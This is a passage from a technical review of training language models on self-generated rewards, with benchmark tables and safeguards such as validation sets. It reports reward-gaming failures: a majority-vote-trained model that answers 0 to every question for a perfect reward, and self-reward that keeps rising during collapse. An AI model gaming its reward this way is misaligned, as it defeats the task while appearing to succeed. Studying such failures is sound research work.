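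Small datasets were an exception. Over 600 updates, training remained stable with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. With 32 problems, the model also moved only half as far from its starting point as with 512. Performance on other benchmarks improved even when nearly all 32 majority answers were wrong. He and colleagues suggest that with so few problems, the model memorises a few answers without changing its general behaviour.

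The results also depend on the starting model. Under majority voting, more than 80 percent of rewards stayed accurate throughout training for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that had been trained on reasoning from DeepSeek R1. For an ordinary Qwen base model of the same size, the figure was near zero by update 200. The Llama 3.1 8B base model failed by update 40.

These results help explain why other papers report clear gains. Prabhudesai and colleagues' method, RENT, rewards low token entropy. They compared this reward with others on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using mathematics benchmarks and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

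| Reward | GSM8K | MATH500 | AMC | AIME | GPQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 90.6% | 76.2% | 42.3% | 11.0% | 31.1% | 50.2% |
| Correct format only | 91.3% | 77.4% | 45.8% | 15.6% | 33.8% | 52.8% |
| Random | 91.0% | 77.4% | 45.9% | 15.6% | 34.2% | 52.8% |
| Majority vote | 93.3% | 82.2% | 52.1% | 17.2% | 34.6% | 55.9% |
| Self-certainty | 92.9% | 78.3% | 52.5% | 20.0% | 33.7% | 55.5% |
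| Low entropy (RENT) | 91.1% | 82.3% | 51.8% | 27.0% | 36.5% | 57.7% |

RENT has the best average, but random rewards achieved about a third of its gain. RENT's lead over majority voting comes entirely from AIME, which has 30 problems. On every benchmark except GSM8K, the models trained on the test questions, though without the answers. The AMC and AIME sets are within the size range that He and colleagues found safe. On GSM8K, which has separate test problems, RENT beat the format reward for only three of six models. Most of those models already scored above 85 percent, so they had little room to improve.

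The gains from Intuitor are better evidence of learning that carries over to new problems. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) introduced the method, which uses self-certainty as the only reward, in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*. They trained the Qwen2.5-3B base model on 7,500 MATH problems and tested it on mathematics and on two programming benchmarks.

| Reward | GSM8K | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval |
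|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% | 23.6% |
| Correct answers | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% | 34.1% |
| Most common answer | 82.0% | 63.6% | 8.6% | 29.9% |
| Self-certainty (Intuitor) | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% | 41.6% |

On mathematics, Intuitor came within about three points of training on correct answers, and it did much better on code. Some of the improvement may come from clearer writing. A smaller model went from 0.2 to 71.1 percent on GSM8K, but it had produced repetitive text before training, and no model learns that much arithmetic from 7,500 problems without answers.

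Later work shows how such training can go wrong. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) gives an example in which Intuitor's average self-certainty rose from 93.74 at the best checkpoint to 101.60 at the last, while the answer was wrong. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a model trained on majority votes that had learned to answer 0 regardless of the question. In one response it correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. Every sampled response also answered 0, so the reward was perfect.

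### The self-confirming loop

Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, measure how a model's confident mistakes distort its own rewards. Suppose that six of ten responses to 17 × 6 end in 96, three in the correct 102 and one in 112. A majority vote gives a reward of 1 to six wrong responses and 0 to three correct ones. The paper's three measures describe this kind of error:

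- Reward noise is the average difference between the reward a response gets and the reward it should get. Here it is (6 + 3) / 10 = 0.9.
- Self-feedback bias is 1 minus the average difference between the reward used in training and the reward based only on the policy's own outputs. It equals 1 when the policy alone determines its rewards.
- Symmetry bias compares the ratio of under-reward to over-reward with the ratio expected from random errors. If 70 percent of responses are correct, random errors would under-reward 2.33 times as much as they over-reward. A lower ratio means that the errors favour wrong responses.

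Symmetry bias is best calculated over a large batch. If the majority answer to a single question is wrong, a majority vote cannot make the symmetry bias for that question negative, no matter how many wrong responses it rewards.

To separate the three effects, Tan and colleagues added artificial errors to correct rewards while training a small Qwen model on arithmetic. More noise lowered final accuracy and eventually caused collapse. At the same noise level, rewarding wrong responses did more harm than failing to reward correct ones, because it pushes the model towards mistakes. Stronger self-feedback helped when the majority answer was right and hurt when it was wrong. A mislabelled preference pair combines both kinds of error, since it raises the wrong response's score and lowers the correct one's.

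They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 17,000 competition problems with various rewards and tested it on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Reward | Average accuracy | Solved at least once in eight tries |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 25.7% | 54.8% |
| Model judges its own responses | 13.4% | 22.5% |
| Share of responses with the same answer | 27.1% | 31.6% |
| Majority vote | 33.0% | 47.1% |
| Self-certainty (Intuitor) | 33.7% | 48.3% |
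| Agreement across reworded questions | 35.3% | 51.2% |
| Two-model ensemble | 37.5% | 52.8% |
| Correct answers | 38.9% | 55.5% |

All but one of the self-generated rewards raised average accuracy, but all of them reduced the share of problems the model could solve in eight tries. This is the expected effect of sharpening, in which the model gives its preferred answer more often and loses some of the alternatives, including correct ones.

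Tan and colleagues propose an ensemble as the remedy. Two policies train on different questions, each contributes eight responses to every question, and their combined answers determine the rewards. When the two policies are unsure of the leading answer, the method also limits how many responses with that answer enter training. At the end, it merges the policies into one model. When Tan and colleagues removed components one at a time, the ensemble mattered most.

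A similar change to RLSF would average the confidence of two different language models before ranking the responses. That would reduce mistakes specific to one model, but not those that both make.

### Fixed labels and changing confidence

RLSF measures confidence once, before PPO begins, so a wrong answer's score doesn't rise as the answer becomes more common during training. In Intuitor, an update that makes the model more certain of a mistake also raises the reward for that mistake.

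Under the sharpening formula, the share in the example stops at 0.64 if the reward is fixed and the penalty always refers to the original model. It reaches 0.83 and beyond only if training restarts from the new model. This protection depends on the strength of the penalty, since with β = 0.1 a single round takes the share above 0.999. Freezing the labels also leaves every existing mistake in place.

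Repeated rounds of relabelling would undo the protection, because the second set of labels would come from a model that had already been trained on the first set, including its mistakes. Correct answers could also disappear from the data, leaving no pair that could teach the reward model to prefer one. If a correct answer has a probability of 0.10, ten random samples have a 65 percent chance of including it. If training lowers the probability to 0.03, that chance falls to 26 percent.

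Confidence can become a less reliable sign of correctness even when the rewards are right. *Momentum for Reasoning* (2026) tracked entropy at critical tokens during training on correct answers. Entropy fell for all responses but fell further for incorrect ones, so the model ended up more confident at those tokens when it was wrong. A second round of CRew-DPO also lost nearly all of the first round's gain on MATH500, even with correct labels.

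Anyone who relabels should keep the original model as the reference for the penalty and remeasure label accuracy before each round. *DE-Venus* (Yang, Zhu et al., 2026) describes software that separates labels used for a single update from labels saved for later rounds. One of its methods replaces a saved label only when evidence from several points in training meets a reliability rule. The software records each change, so users can trace a bad label to the round that introduced it.

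### Known answers and early stopping

A small validation set of questions with known answers is the most useful safeguard. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) found that training on majority-vote answers worked as well as training on correct answers on two datasets but collapsed on a third. Such a validation set reliably showed when to stop training to preserve the best performance. The model's own reward can't show this because it keeps rising during a collapse.

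If the true label accuracy is 63 percent, a set of about 360 questions with one correct-incorrect pair each is enough to estimate it to within five points. Extra pairs from the same questions add less information than pairs from new questions, because label errors within a question are related.

Known answers can also correct the labels. If only D is correct in the example, an answer key reverses all three wrong labels. CRew-DPO combines correctness with confidence in this way. The simplest version for RLSF would use answer-key labels where they exist and confidence labels elsewhere.

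Yang and colleagues report that some configurations with 10 percent of the labels did better than training on all of them. One method in their software keeps an unlabelled question only if the way its rewards change over time suggests a reliable label. Another compares the model's internal states on unlabelled questions with those on verified ones. Both methods were designed for policy training without preference pairs, so the 10 percent figure may not carry over to RLSF.

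He and colleagues compare starting models by how quickly they collapse. They train each model on majority votes with deliberately aggressive settings and count the updates until fewer than 1 percent of the rewards are accurate. For seven models, this took between 14 and 195 updates, and the models that lasted longer generally gained more from ordinary training on correct answers. The test used 1.19 billion tokens, compared with 6.66 billion for full training runs. It needs correct answers to check whether the rewards are accurate, although they describe it as needing none.

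### Consistency checks

*ConsistRM* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a judge on its own verdicts but checks each verdict against earlier ones. The judge compares two responses eight times, writing a critique and choosing a winner each time. A vote for one response counts as −1 and a vote for the other as +1. The method adds the average of the current votes to the average of all past labels for that pair. The sign of the sum becomes the new label, and a sum of zero gives no reward. If the current average is −0.2 and the past average is 0.5, the sum is 0.3, so the new label is +1, in line with the earlier preference.

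Label accuracy rose from 80.25 to 91.5 percent over 320 updates. The table shows average accuracy on five reward-model benchmarks for judges based on Qwen3-8B.

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 70.9% |
| Majority vote among current verdicts | 71.7% |
| Human labels | 72.5% |
| ConsistRM without past labels | 70.4% |
| ConsistRM | 73.5% |

Without past labels, all the benefit disappeared. These labels work partly like RLSF's frozen ones, because they stop a temporary change in the judge from immediately changing its training data. But they can also preserve an early mistake for a long time.

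ConsistRM gives a small extra reward to critiques that resemble the others. When Liang and colleagues based this reward on token confidence instead, a smaller model's accuracy on two benchmarks fell from 68.2 to 65.4 percent. They think the judge learned to write overconfident but wrong tokens. They used human labels to remove examples that the judge already got right every time, although they present the method as free of human labels.

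Confidence labels have no repeated verdicts to compare, but RLSF could instead measure confidence in the same ten answers under two or three wordings of the question and keep only the pairs whose order stays the same. The result for reworded questions in the table from Tan and colleagues is encouraging, though it measures agreement between answers, not the order of their confidences. Pairs would still pass this check if a misconception put them in the same wrong order under every wording.

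### Confidence-weighted updates

Another approach reduces the effect of uncertain labels. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence-Orchestrated Self-Evolution against Uncertain LLM Feedback*, introduce COSE, in which one model writes questions, checks them, answers them and judges the answers. PPO multiplies each update to the answering role by

weight = question quality × confidence in the quality check × confidence in the judgement

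with a minimum of 0.1 and a maximum of 1. Confidence here is 1 minus the average token entropy of the written feedback, scaled so that a uniform distribution gives 0.

In one example, a tank holds 240 litres, fills at 12 litres a minute and leaks 4 litres a minute. The model divides 240 by 12 and answers 20 minutes, but the correct answer is 30. The three factors are 0.51, 0.62 and 0.31, so the example gets the minimum weight, 0.1. A correctly solved problem in the same figure gets a weight of 0.67.

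Removing the weights lowered average mathematics accuracy from 79.64 to 69.28 percent for a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 81.41 to 68.92 percent for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. But the paper's results are hard to believe, because it also reports that the small Qwen model improved from 44 to 95 percent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and from 30 to 83 percent on GPQA. A model can't gain that much knowledge by practising on questions it wrote itself, so leaked test questions or a scoring error seem more likely. The effect of removing the weights needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

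Weighting also fails on the most harmful errors. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that feedback can be confident and wrong, and that repeated training may reinforce such errors. In the four-response example, if only D is correct and each pair is weighted by its confidence gap, the three mislabelled pairs have gaps of 0.75, 0.50 and 0.45. Together they receive 74 percent of the total weight, compared with 50 percent when all pairs count equally. Thresholds on the gap have the same weakness, and label smoothing limits the damage without correcting the order.

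### Signs and checks

The checks below use a few hundred questions that have known answers and are never used for training. Length needs its own check because a length-based rule made label errors so destructive in the tests by Wilson and colleagues. Intuitor's 3-billion-parameter model also wrote much longer responses than the model trained on correct answers.

| Check | How to measure it | Warning sign |
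|---|---|---|
| Within-prompt accuracy of labels | Count how often the correct response has the higher confidence in correct-incorrect pairs | Accuracy is near 50 percent, or drops after relabelling |
| Accuracy by confidence gap | Group the same pairs by gap and compare the accuracy of each group | Labels with wide gaps are no more accurate than labels with narrow ones |
| Correlation of reward with length | Correlate reward with length among responses to the same prompt, then do the same for correctness | Reward depends on length much more than correctness does |
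| Confidence and accuracy over time | Measure both on the same questions at every checkpoint | Confidence keeps rising while accuracy stays flat or falls |
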